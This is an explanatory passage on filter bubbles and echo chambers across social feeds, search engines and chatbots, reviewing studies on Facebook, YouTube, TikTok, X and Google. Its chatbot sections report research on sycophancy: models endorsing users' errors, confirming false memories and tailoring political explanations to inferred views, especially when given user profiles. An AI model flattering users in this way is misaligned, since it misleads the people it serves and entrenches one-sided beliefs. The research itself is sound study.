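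The change limits the effect that better friend suggestions could have on a person's feed. If Karl wrote a tenth of the posts Marta viewed from friends, his posts would take up less than 2% of her time on Facebook. Strangers' posts could show her a wider range of views than her friends' posts do, since most of her friends share her politics. But she could see more strangers' posts without getting to know any of the people who wrote them.

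## How much is the algorithm and how much is choice

Researchers estimate how much friends, ranking and choice each contribute to one-sided news by comparing what a person's contacts share, what the feed shows and what the person opens. In the invented example of Marta, right-leaning posts made up 20% of the political posts her contacts shared, 12% of those in her feed and 4% of those she opened.

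Whether ranking or clicking matters more for Marta depends partly on how the effect is measured. In percentage points they matter equally, because each lowers the share of right-leaning posts by 8 points. In odds, her own choices matter more, because ranking cuts the odds of a right-leaning post by 45%, from 20:80 to 12:88, and her clicking then cuts them by 69%, to 4:96.

### Facebook in 2014

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) measured these stages with Facebook's own records. From July 2014 to January 2015, the researchers followed 10.1 million American users who gave their political views on their profiles. Software picked out "hard" news, on subjects such as politics and world affairs, and the researchers scored each story by the average politics of the users who shared it. A story shared mainly by conservatives counted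 as cross-cutting for a liberal. The score does not measure the story's own slant, so a neutral report on a subject that mostly interests conservatives could count as cross-cutting for Marta.

| Share of hard news that is cross-cutting | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If they got news from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by their friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in their feeds | about 23% | about 34% |
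| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

The last two rows are estimates from the ratios Bakshy and colleagues reported. Ranking made liberals 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than a like-minded one, and conservatives 5% less likely. Among the stories they saw, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting one, and conservatives 17% less likely.

Friends made the largest difference, especially for liberals. The paper also concluded that people's choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did. Its figures support this for conservatives, but among liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. Both effects were far smaller than those in Marta's invented funnel.

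The method may also miss part of the algorithm's influence. A link at the top of the feed was 10–15% more likely to get a click than the same link in 40th place. Bakshy and colleagues adjusted for position when estimating the effect of choice, but estimated the effect of ranking only from whether a story appeared on the screen. If the feed moved a story down and the user still saw it, any clicks lost to its lower position would count towards neither effect.

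Critics objected most to the sample. In the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan calculated that the sample covered only about 4% of users, because 9% stated their politics on their profiles and the researchers could interpret 46% of those statements. People who advertise their politics may well read political news differently from everyone else. In *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, Hargittai (2015) criticised the article for giving this selection so little prominence.

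The researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that their sample was 25% of active American adults on Facebook, who are only some of its users. They accepted that the sample was unusual. About 31% of men stated an identifiable ideology, compared with 22% of women, and frequent users were more likely to state one. In a preliminary analysis, people with weaker political identities had more cross-cutting news at every stage. The study may therefore make the average user's news look more one-sided than it was, but this does not show whether the study overstates the role of choice.

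Facebook also employed the researchers and paid for the work. They said the company placed no restrictions on design or publication beyond compliance with its data policy and ethics review. Sandvig objected mainly that their interpretation shifted attention to users, even though the results showed that the algorithm modestly reduced cross-cutting news. Quartz's *Facebook’s “proof” that it’s not a political echo chamber* pointed out that outsiders could not check the findings because Facebook did not disclose how its algorithm worked.

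### Different outlets or different articles

Another way to judge the effect of a feed is to measure how separate liberal and conservative audiences are before and after ranking. Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, adapted a measure from research on racial segregation. For each item, they calculate what share of its audience is conservative. They then average that share over everything conservatives read, do the same for liberals, and subtract:

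segregation = Σ (Cⱼ / C)(Cⱼ / Vⱼ) − Σ (Lⱼ / L)(Cⱼ / Vⱼ)

Cⱼ and Lⱼ are the numbers of conservative and liberal visits to item j, Vⱼ is their sum, and C and L are the totals for all items. The result is 0 if both groups divide their visits among the items in the same way and 1 if they visit none of the same items.

Suppose ten liberals and ten conservatives each read one of two columns in the same newspaper.

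| | Liberal readers | Conservative readers | Conservative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column A | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Column B | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Whole newspaper | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The average for conservatives is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For liberals it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so segregation, the difference between the two, is 0.36. But if a researcher records only which newspaper people read, both averages are 0.5 and segregation is zero.

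The largest study of Facebook's feed, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), used aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. It compared the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds with what did appear and what people engaged with. Ideological segregation was high and increased at each step. The study also found a large body of news that only conservatives read, which contained most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated as misinformation.

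Solomon Messing, who worked on the 2015 study and later left Facebook, disputes the finding about ranking. He argues in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that segregation rose after ranking only when the researchers grouped stories by website. When they treated each web page separately, segregation was higher overall but ranking did not change it. Grouping by website is especially misleading for a site like YouTube, which hosts videos from both the far left and the far right.

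Messing's objection is sound, although he had an earlier result to defend, and González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warned that website figures understate segregation. However, the zero is an average. According to Messing, segregation rose slightly after ranking for links shared by users and pages, and fell for links shared in Facebook groups. Ranking also seemed to shift both liberals' and conservatives' feeds toward liberal news. If both shift equally, the gap between them stays the same, but liberals see less from the other side and conservatives see more.

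Segregation also cannot show whether two audiences read news with a different slant. If liberals in one city and conservatives in another each read neutral local news, they read entirely different articles but get no partisan news. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, therefore measured slant directly. They trained a language model on experts' ratings and used it to score about a million articles that American outlets published in 2019. After they merged the most extreme scores, the scale ran from −2.5 on the left to +2.5 on the right. Their index is

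polarisation = (average slant of Republicans' news − average slant of Democrats' news) / 5

For articles that people clicked on Facebook, the index was 0.16, or 89% of the distance between an average *New York Times* article and an average Fox News article. When the researchers gave every article its outlet's average slant, the index fell to 0.10, because outlet averages miss differences between the articles that Democrats and Republicans chose or received from the same outlets.

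Most of the gap was already there before anyone clicked. The index for articles that appeared on people's screens was 0.13, or 83% of the figure for clicks. Braghieri and colleagues' measure of exposure includes the effects of friends and followed pages as well as ranking. The 2015 study divides the process differently, so its emphasis on choice conflicts with this result less than it seems to. In its figures, too, nearly all the fall in liberals' cross-cutting news came before they clicked.

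To estimate the role of friends, Braghieri and colleagues calculated what people would have seen if their feeds had simply reflected what their friends shared. The gap in exposure would have been at least 60% of its actual size. The remainder, at most 40%, includes the effect of pages that people chose to follow as well as that of the algorithm. The researchers call the figure a rough benchmark. They combined sharing data from 2019 with friendship data from the 2015 study, so the estimate would be wrong if friendships had become much more political, or much less, in the meantime.

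They also compared news reached through social media with news reached through a news site's homepage, using a separate panel of people who shared their browsing records. The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' news was 0.52 points on the slant scale when they started from social media and 0.50 when they started from a homepage. Among homepage readers, almost all of the gap came from which outlets they visited. Among readers of the same outlet, the gap was 0.01 for those who came through the homepage and 0.12 for those who came through social media, though the second figure is only weakly significant. Without social media, people might therefore read news that is just as partisan by going straight to their favourite sites.

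### Homepages and human editors

In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) found a similar pattern in earlier browsing records. They studied about 50,000 Americans who had installed a Microsoft browser toolbar and regularly read news in the spring of 2013. They rated each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican, from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for Newsmax. They then measured how far apart two randomly chosen people's usual outlets were on this scale.

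For news reports, the distance was 0.11 when people went directly to a site and 0.12 when they came through social media. For opinion pieces, it was 0.13 when they went directly and 0.17 when they came through social media. Yet people also read more from the opposing side when they came through social media.

People who find news through social media can differ more in their average reading and still see more from the other side, because most people who visit news sites directly use very few. Suppose Marta reads ten articles on the homepage of *USA Today*, which is rated 0.47 on a scale where higher numbers are further right. Her average is close to the political centre, but she reads nothing from a right-leaning outlet. If she instead finds ten articles through social media, eight from the *New York Times* (0.31) and two from Fox News (0.59), her average falls to 0.37. That is further from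 a typical conservative reader's average, but a fifth of her articles now come from a right-leaning outlet.

Personalisation did not always go with greater separation. Google News tailored its results to the reader, but the distance between people who found news reports there was only 0.07. Flaxman and colleagues could not tell whether algorithms, friends or readers' own choices caused the extra distance on social media. But social media accounted for only 6% of the news reports people read, and only 1 in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to substantive news. Social media has since become a much more important source of news. By 2025, according to a survey that Braghieri and colleagues cite, 54% of American adults got news there, more than from television.

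Human editors choose the recommendations on a news site without personalisation, so their choices are a fairer comparison for an algorithm than a perfectly varied feed. Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018) made this comparison at the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*. They took 1,000 articles and the three recommendations that editors had placed beside each, and simulated what several algorithms would have recommended from a pool of nearly 22,000 articles. For algorithms that needed reading histories, they used those of 500 readers.

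| Who or what recommends | Average topic distance from the current article |
|---|---|
| Editors | 91.3 |
| Most popular articles | 95.6 |
| Collaborative filtering, current article only | 90.0 |
| Collaborative filtering, reader's history | 116.0 |
| Content-based filtering, reader's history | 96.2 |
| Random choice | 114.6 |

Most differences between the methods were small compared with the variation within each one. Editors' selections were no more varied than the algorithms', and often came from the same section of the newspaper. Collaborative filtering based on a reader's history recommended about as varied a set of articles as random choice did, and Möller and colleagues concluded that personalisation can increase variety.

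The distances in the table, though, are measured from the article on the screen, not from what the reader usually reads. If Marta usually reads about nursing but opens an article about trade, three recommendations about nursing would score as highly varied, even though they match her usual reading. The study therefore shows that these algorithms did not keep readers on the topic of the current article, but it does not show that they broadened anyone's reading. Möller and colleagues also left out political viewpoints, and all the articles came from one quality newspaper.

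### Bots with a person's history

Researchers cannot tell just from seeing that someone watches a lot of partisan videos on YouTube whether that person wanted them or followed recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) separated the two with automated accounts (bots). Several bots first watched the same videos as a real person, which gave YouTube the same evidence about each bot's tastes. One bot then kept watching whatever the person had watched next, while the others picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.

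The bots start out identical, so any later difference comes from how they select videos. Suppose 40% of the videos Marta later watched were partisan, compared with 25% for a bot that had her history but followed recommendations. Her own choices, including searches and links from elsewhere, would then have added 15 percentage points to the share from recommendations alone.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average than the real users. The difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan videos. In another test, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. After about 30 of these, the recommendations beside each video no longer reflected the earlier viewing, while those on the homepage changed more gradually.

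These results are good evidence that YouTube was not pushing its most partisan viewers to watch more partisan content than they wanted. They do not show that the recommendations were neutral, because the 25% in Marta's example might still be higher than the share in a random selection of videos. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped the histories that the bots copied.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues studied people instead of bots, combining the 2020 browsing records of 1,181 Americans with survey answers. Viewing of alternative and extremist channels was concentrated in a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites, and people who did not subscribe rarely saw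 recommendations for them. Subscribing is a choice, but it also leads YouTube to recommend more from the same channel. The study began after YouTube had said it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so it cannot show how the subscribers first found the channels.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, 2025) ran 323 experiments on TikTok, where contacts matter less, using accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. They first had each account watch videos favouring one party, then recorded what TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more content matching their side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

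The difference between the Republican and Democratic accounts remained after adjusting for the popularity of videos and channels, and came mainly from videos attacking the other party. By the usual definition, the Republican accounts were in a stronger filter bubble, while the Democratic accounts were shown more opposing videos, many of them hostile. The experiments cannot show why TikTok treated the accounts differently, and they cover only one election year.

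In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) audited X by running 120 accounts before the same election. The algorithm mostly showed left-leaning and right-leaning accounts more content from their own side and less from the other. Audits like these measure what a platform shows to accounts that behave in a fixed way, which real people seldom do.

### Why reviews disagree

Reviewers of this research have reached different conclusions. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 peer-reviewed quantitative studies of social media published up to the end of 2023, selected from 1,706 records. Studies of who connects with whom and computational analyses of platform data tended to support the idea of echo chambers, while surveys and studies of all the media people use tended to challenge it. Similarly, in an earlier review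 of 55 studies, those based on platform records found echo chambers and those based on people's own reports did not.

The two kinds of study could reach opposite conclusions about Marta because they measure different things, and neither measures what the algorithm did. A researcher who maps her online contacts finds that most are left-wing nurses and concludes that she is in an echo chamber. Another asks where she gets her news, learns that she watches the evening bulletin and argues with Karl at family dinners, and concludes that she is not.

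Hartmann and colleagues deliberately use "echo chamber" for both echo chambers and filter bubbles. Their review can explain why researchers disagree about whether like-minded groups exist, but it can't show how much recommender systems contribute to them. Much of the research also comes from the United States, where two parties make it easy to sort people and news into sides. In a country with eight parties, a researcher would first have to decide which count as opposing.

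Results also differ by platform. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) cites research that found more ideological segregation on Facebook than on Reddit, where even users with extreme views had more mixed interactions. Differences in design could explain this, but so could differences in who uses each site and why.

### When each trains the other

Sandvig rejects the comparison between choice and algorithm. Users can choose only from what the algorithm shows them, and the algorithm learns from what they choose. In Sandvig's view, the two always act together, so it makes no sense to ask which limits users more.

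The algorithm and choice act one after the other, but that alone doesn't prevent us from comparing them. If Marta's clicking cuts the odds of a right-leaning post by 69% in any feed, we can calculate how many of the political posts she opened would lean right in four situations.

| | Marta opens posts at random | Marta clicks as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 20% | 7% |
| Ranked feed | 12% | 4% |

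Switching off the ranking would add 3 points if she clicked as usual and 8 points if she opened posts at random. Both figures are correct because the ranking's effect depends on how she chooses which posts to open, so no single number measures the algorithm's share.

Separating the algorithm's effect from the user's choice is harder when the app learns from that choice. The app ranks Karl's posts low because Marta used to scroll past them. If she had read them, the ranking might have left right-leaning posts at 20%. But her scrolling changed her feed only because the app was recording it. The fall from 20% to 12% needed both her behaviour and software that learns from it, and no calculation can divide it between them.

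The algorithm also affects how contacts influence what people see. Shaw used Meta's data on American news sharing from 2017 to 2019 to measure how strongly sharing by one political group predicted what other groups saw. By this measure, homophily on Facebook rose by 117% when the company updated its algorithm. The update more likely changed which friends' posts reached people, since most are unlikely to have replaced their friends so suddenly. Friend suggestions matter too. Messing later acknowledged that the 2015 study's claim about individual choice had ignored both these suggestions and the way a site's design guides what people do.

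Researchers can answer narrower questions. They can randomly assign people to different feeds to find out what happens to Marta's reading if the company changes the ranking and she keeps her habits. "What happens to political views when the feed is changed" covers experiments of this kind. They can also test how her feed changes if she changes her habits, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with bots. Both results may change over time, because people adapt to a new feed and the feed keeps adjusting to their behaviour.

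Sandvig would not treat Marta's choices and the ranking as equivalent even if researchers could show that their effects were the same size. Marta makes her own choices, while a company determines the ranking through a process that users may not understand or even know about. If she scrolls past one of Karl's posts, she knows it exists and can go back to it, but if the app leaves it out, she may think he hasn't posted anything.

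## Search results and chatbot answers

People see content in a feed without asking for it, but a search starts with a query, and the wording of that query can determine the results. Suppose Marta and Karl both want to know whether hospital cuts have done any harm. If they type the same words and get different results because of the data the search engine has stored about them, the results are personalised. But if Marta types "hospital cuts patient deaths" and Karl types "hospital savings success", they will get different pages even from a search engine that has no data on either of them. Only the use of stored data about them can create a filter bubble. The difference in wording is closer to selective exposure, although neither of them may have meant to avoid the other side.

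### What Google personalises

Google now personalises ordinary results less than Pariser's story about two searches for "BP" suggests. According to Google's *How Search works with your activity*, most searches return the same results to anyone who types the same query in the same place. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2018) reported that Danny Sullivan of Google called personalisation "very light" and said that location and language had far more influence.

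When Google does use someone's history, it may reorder the links, or put videos above web pages for a person who prefers videos. Signed-in users can see at the bottom of the page whether their results are personalised, and a "Try without" link shows them the results without personalisation. Marta could use this link to check whether her history had changed what she saw about hospital cuts. Google's help pages don't give the share of searches it personalises, so outsiders can't tell how large a share "most" means.

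Google's written answers are becoming more personal. AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, has a feature called Personal Intelligence that draws on a user's other Google apps if the user opts in. Google first offered it to paying subscribers, who could connect Gmail and Google Photos. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) announced in March that the feature was available across the United States. In November the company added Google Wallet, with Google Drive and the Gemini chatbot to follow, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). Google also began tailoring AI Mode and the AI summaries in its search results to a person's recent searches.

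The uses Google advertises are practical, such as planning a trip, preparing a tax return or explaining physics to a tennis fan with a tennis example. None of these would cut Marta off from Karl's opinions. But software that writes answers can adapt their emphasis, tone and what they leave out, while software that ranks links can mostly change only the order.

### What Google shows and what people open

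The best evidence about real searches predates these written answers. Around the 2018 and 2020 elections, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, asked Americans to install a browser extension that saved every page of Google results they saw. The final version, which *Nature* published in 2023, covers 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge*.

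The researchers scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans). They measured the gap between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats. These figures are from the 2022 version, which had slightly larger samples.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
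| News sites they opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In 2020 the gap in what Google showed people was about as large as that between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The gap in the sites they visited overall was about as large as that between Fox News and Breitbart, which is further to the right than Fox News.

The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' results includes the effect of wording as well as any personalisation, because people typed their own queries. Unless the two effects cancelled out, neither made much difference to which sites people saw. People's queries and characteristics such as age could largely explain the small difference that remained. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, told Stening that the team had been looking for strong personalisation by party since 2013 and had never found it.

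However, the scores apply to whole sites, so like the outlet averages in the Facebook studies, they don't capture differences between articles on the same site. The extension also recorded only the first page of results, and only on desktop computers.

### Queries that lean one way

Leung and Urminsky (2025) argue in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people tend to put their existing beliefs into their search terms, and that search engines designed to return the most relevant pages then return pages that fit those beliefs. For example, a page on the benefits of caffeine matches "caffeine health benefits" better than a page that weighs benefits against risks. They tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants.

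In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, and wrote a search term for each. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way or the other, so most were neutral. The correlation between people's beliefs and the direction of their terms ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. Even at 0.24, beliefs account for about 6% of the variation in direction.

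Few people seem to do this on purpose. Another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, but only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed.

To test how one-sided search terms affect beliefs, Leung and Urminsky assigned the terms at random. Some people googled "nuclear energy is good" and others "nuclear energy is bad", and then everyone gave an opinion. The researchers report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. It was 0.29 for crime rates, a small effect, and 1.39 for nuclear energy, a very large one. In a check on the caffeine study, people assigned different search terms saw identical results, and their beliefs did not differ, so it was the results that had changed people's minds, not the wording of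 the search terms.

The effect also extended to behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

These large effects come from making everybody use a one-sided search term, which most people don't do on their own. In a study of 751 people that was closer to ordinary searching, half searched for information about caffeine in their own words and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in how favourably people viewed caffeine beforehand shrank, on average, to 0.64 points among those who used their own words and 0.55 points among those who used the balanced phrase. People's own wording therefore helped them keep their earlier beliefs, but most of the difference remained even after the balanced search.

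Users found it hard to correct the problem themselves. A second search made no difference. Asking people beforehand to imagine what the opposite search term would have shown roughly halved the effect.

Changing the results worked better. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine and asked 770 people to use it to find out how thinking abilities change with age. Half got results for their own search terms, while the other half got a mixture of hopeful and gloomy pages regardless of what they typed. The group shown the mixture finished with a more positive view, scoring 3.88 on the researchers' scale against 3.28 for the others. Both groups rated their results as equally useful and relevant. This matters commercially because a search engine would soon lose users if broader results annoyed them.

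The higher average shows that people took in material they had not asked for, but not that optimists and pessimists moved closer together, since everyone might have shifted by the same amount. Most people's opinions about caffeine and ageing are also fairly weak. Leung and Urminsky expect broader results to have less effect on subjects where people resist changing their minds, and hospital funding is surely one of those for Marta.

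### Asking a chatbot instead

People ask chatbots questions in whole sentences, which leave more room for opinion than the two or three keywords of a web search. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) compared chatbots with search engines in a study of 115 Americans. Each person researched one controversial subject, such as universal health care or the cancellation of student debt, and wrote a short essay on it. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the rest used a GPT-4 chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same 47 documents, with roughly equal numbers for and against.

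The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries that favoured their own view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The difference averaged 1 percentage point with the search engine and 15 to 16 points with the chatbots, whether or not the chatbots linked to sources.

Chatbot users' attitudes did not shift further towards their own side than search engine users' did, and their essays were no more one-sided. But when all the participants then read two new articles, one on each side, the chatbot users more strongly favoured the one they agreed with. On a five-point scale of agreement, they rated it 1.8 to 1.9 points above the other, compared with 0.8 points among search engine users.

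Counting queries probably exaggerates the contrast, because search engine users also choose which links to open. On average, they opened 4.5 links to articles on their own side and 3.3 to articles on the other. Chatbot users may make some of that selection earlier, when they write their question. Each group also had only about 40 people, who used a 2023 model for a single session, so the results are an early indication of how people behave with chatbots.

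In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 new participants a chatbot set up to either support or oppose each participant's view. They compared both groups with the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbots in the first experiment.

| | Supporting chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of queries for one's own view | 43 points | 16 points | 12 points |
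| Lead of essay sentences for one's own view | 52 points | 35 points | 16 points |

The supporting chatbot had a large effect on what people asked. If it told Marta that the cuts were a disaster, she might next ask how many patients had died rather than whether anyone had benefited. People who used it also moved 0.27 points further towards their own side on a six-point scale, while those who used the neutral chatbot did not move. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants did not rate the supporting chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. Pariser's complaint that users can't see the filtering applies here too, since readers easily take an answer that agrees with them for a fair one.

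### Memory and flattery

Sharma and colleagues told their chatbot to take sides, but commercial chatbots can do so without instructions. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is known as sycophancy. Many commercial chatbots now also store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with this kind of memory, separates three forms of sycophancy: accepting a user's factual errors, endorsing a user's exaggerated value judgements, and confirming "memories" that the system never stored.

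In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real conversations to test whether knowing a user makes a chatbot more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models a set of personal dilemmas, with and without information from a student's conversations. Another language model judged whether each reply pointed out anything the person asking had done wrong. For example, if Marta asks whether she was right to shout at Karl over dinner, a sycophantic reply finds no fault with her.

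A short profile of the user, like those a memory feature stores, increased this sort of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout, but that model became 25% more agreeable when it had the conversations themselves. Neither the profile nor the conversations significantly changed GPT 5.1, so memory doesn't necessarily make a chatbot flatter its user.

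Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics, and asked the students how well each explanation reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students and Claude for 45%. In those cases the students' ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale. This is the closest result to a filter bubble in the original sense, because the software inferred someone's politics from unrelated conversations and adjusted its explanations to match. However, the effect was modest, and the study covered 38 students and models from 2025.

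*From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026), a larger comparison of models, found a similar effect. Placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. A chatbot that wrongly agreed with Marta 20 times in 100 without a profile would do so about 27 times with one. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Conversations that revealed something about the user, without any profile, raised the rate by only about 2 points.

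Whether a chatbot has a profile of the user may matter more than what the profile contains. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same questions with many different profiles. In 58% of the cases of sycophancy, at least three-quarters of the profiles triggered it, while under 6% of cases depended on a few particular profiles. Marta's profile and Karl's would then usually have the same effect of making the chatbot more agreeable. Marta and Karl could still end up further apart in their opinions, because each would have worded the question to include a different opinion for the chatbot to agree with.

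All three sets of results describe what models write. None measures whether people end up with narrower views after months of using a chatbot with a memory, or whether they believe the flattery.

### Chatbots that give the other side

A chatbot can also supply what Marta's feed leaves out. She can ask it for the best case for hospital cuts and press it on the weak points, without finding a conservative willing to explain. In Sharma and colleagues' second experiment, people who used the opposing chatbot wrote the most balanced essays. But they did not ask significantly more balanced questions than people who used the neutral chatbot, or view an article from the other side significantly more favourably. They had learned the opposing arguments well enough to write them down, but that doesn't mean they were persuaded.

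A passing mention of the opposing view does not seem to be enough to offset the slant of a one-sided query. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's answers to such queries. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, yet people's beliefs still shifted in the direction of the query, with a Cohen's d of about 0.5 for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. The effect was much smaller than with Google results for nuclear energy, about the same for gas prices, and larger for crime rates.

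Answers that gave substantial space to several points of view did better. In another of their experiments, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. The researchers had instructed one version to give the most relevant answer and another to cover pros, cons and different perspectives, both in about 250 words. People who got the broader answer finished with a more positive view of ageing (3.98 against 3.40) and found their answer just as useful and relevant as the other group found theirs. The experiment tested the effect of one answer to one question, so it provides little evidence about how a long exchange would change someone's mind.

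A company could build this breadth into a chatbot by changing its instructions, without redesigning a search engine. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's Bing, which used GPT-4, sometimes did something similar by turning "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons", but one-sided queries about caffeine still shifted people's beliefs. Leaving the choice to users might also work, since 84% of 101 people said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. However, people who like the idea may not press the button when they are sure they are right.

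## How feeds present opponents

Pariser feared that ranking would make the other side disappear from people's feeds. A rival account is that ranking by engagement may show people more of the other side, but in its most provocative form. If Pariser is right, Marta's ranked feed should contain fewer conservatives than a chronological one, whereas if the rival account is right, it should contain at least as many, and they should be angrier.

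Early support for the rival account came from data on what people share. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people on Facebook and Twitter were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents than other posts. This correlation did not show how much the platforms' algorithms contributed, because people who choose to follow angry accounts will share angry posts even from a chronological feed.

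### How an angry reply counts as interest

Suppose a commentator whom Marta doesn't follow writes that nurses are overpaid, and she replies that he has obviously never worked a night shift. The model treats her reply as a sign that similar posts suit her, so X finds her more of them and scores them higher (see "How a feed predicts what a person will like"). Marta replies to a few of those too, and her replies count as further evidence that she wants such posts.

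A model that treats every reply as a sign of interest, whatever its content, is enough to create the loop, even if nobody intends to start arguments. Marta could weaken the loop by tapping "not interested", but Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that users rarely tell platforms so directly what they want, so platforms rely mainly on engagement.

### Twitter's two feeds compared

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each participant to separate the algorithm's effect from that of people's choice of whom to follow. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. On average, only two or three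 tweets appeared in both sets.

Participants then rated the tweets in random order. For each political tweet, they said which way it leaned, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Milli and colleagues gave these percentages in an earlier version of the paper, except for the share of moderate tweets, which is the remainder after subtracting the left-leaning and right-leaning shares.

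| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Moderate | 41% | 34% |
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |

Ranking raised the other side's share by almost half, whereas a filter bubble would have lowered it. Moderate tweets lost ground.

In the hostile tweets, conservatives attacked people like Marta and vice versa. Readers therefore formed their picture of the other side partly from tweets by people who dislike it.

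Milli and colleagues found that participants felt worse about their opponents after reading ranked tweets than after reading chronological ones, by 0.17 standard deviations. On their scale, where zero means no change, the average was −0.108 for the chronological feed and −0.147 for the ranked one. The chronological feed therefore also made people feel slightly worse about their opponents, and ranking increased the effect by about a third. The averages count every non-political tweet as zero, so a feed with more political tweets could score worse even if those tweets were no nastier.

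People rated the tweets in the engagement-ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less. The researchers therefore built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people said they wanted thus came closer to producing a filter bubble than ranking by engagement did.

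That result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and tweets from the reader's own side did not become more prominent.

About 77% of the participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and more than half were under 35. They also judged tweets one at a time, which is not how people scroll, and reported their feelings immediately. The audit is good evidence about what Twitter's ranking selected in early 2023, but weaker evidence about how its users came to feel about each other.

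### Values and arguments on X

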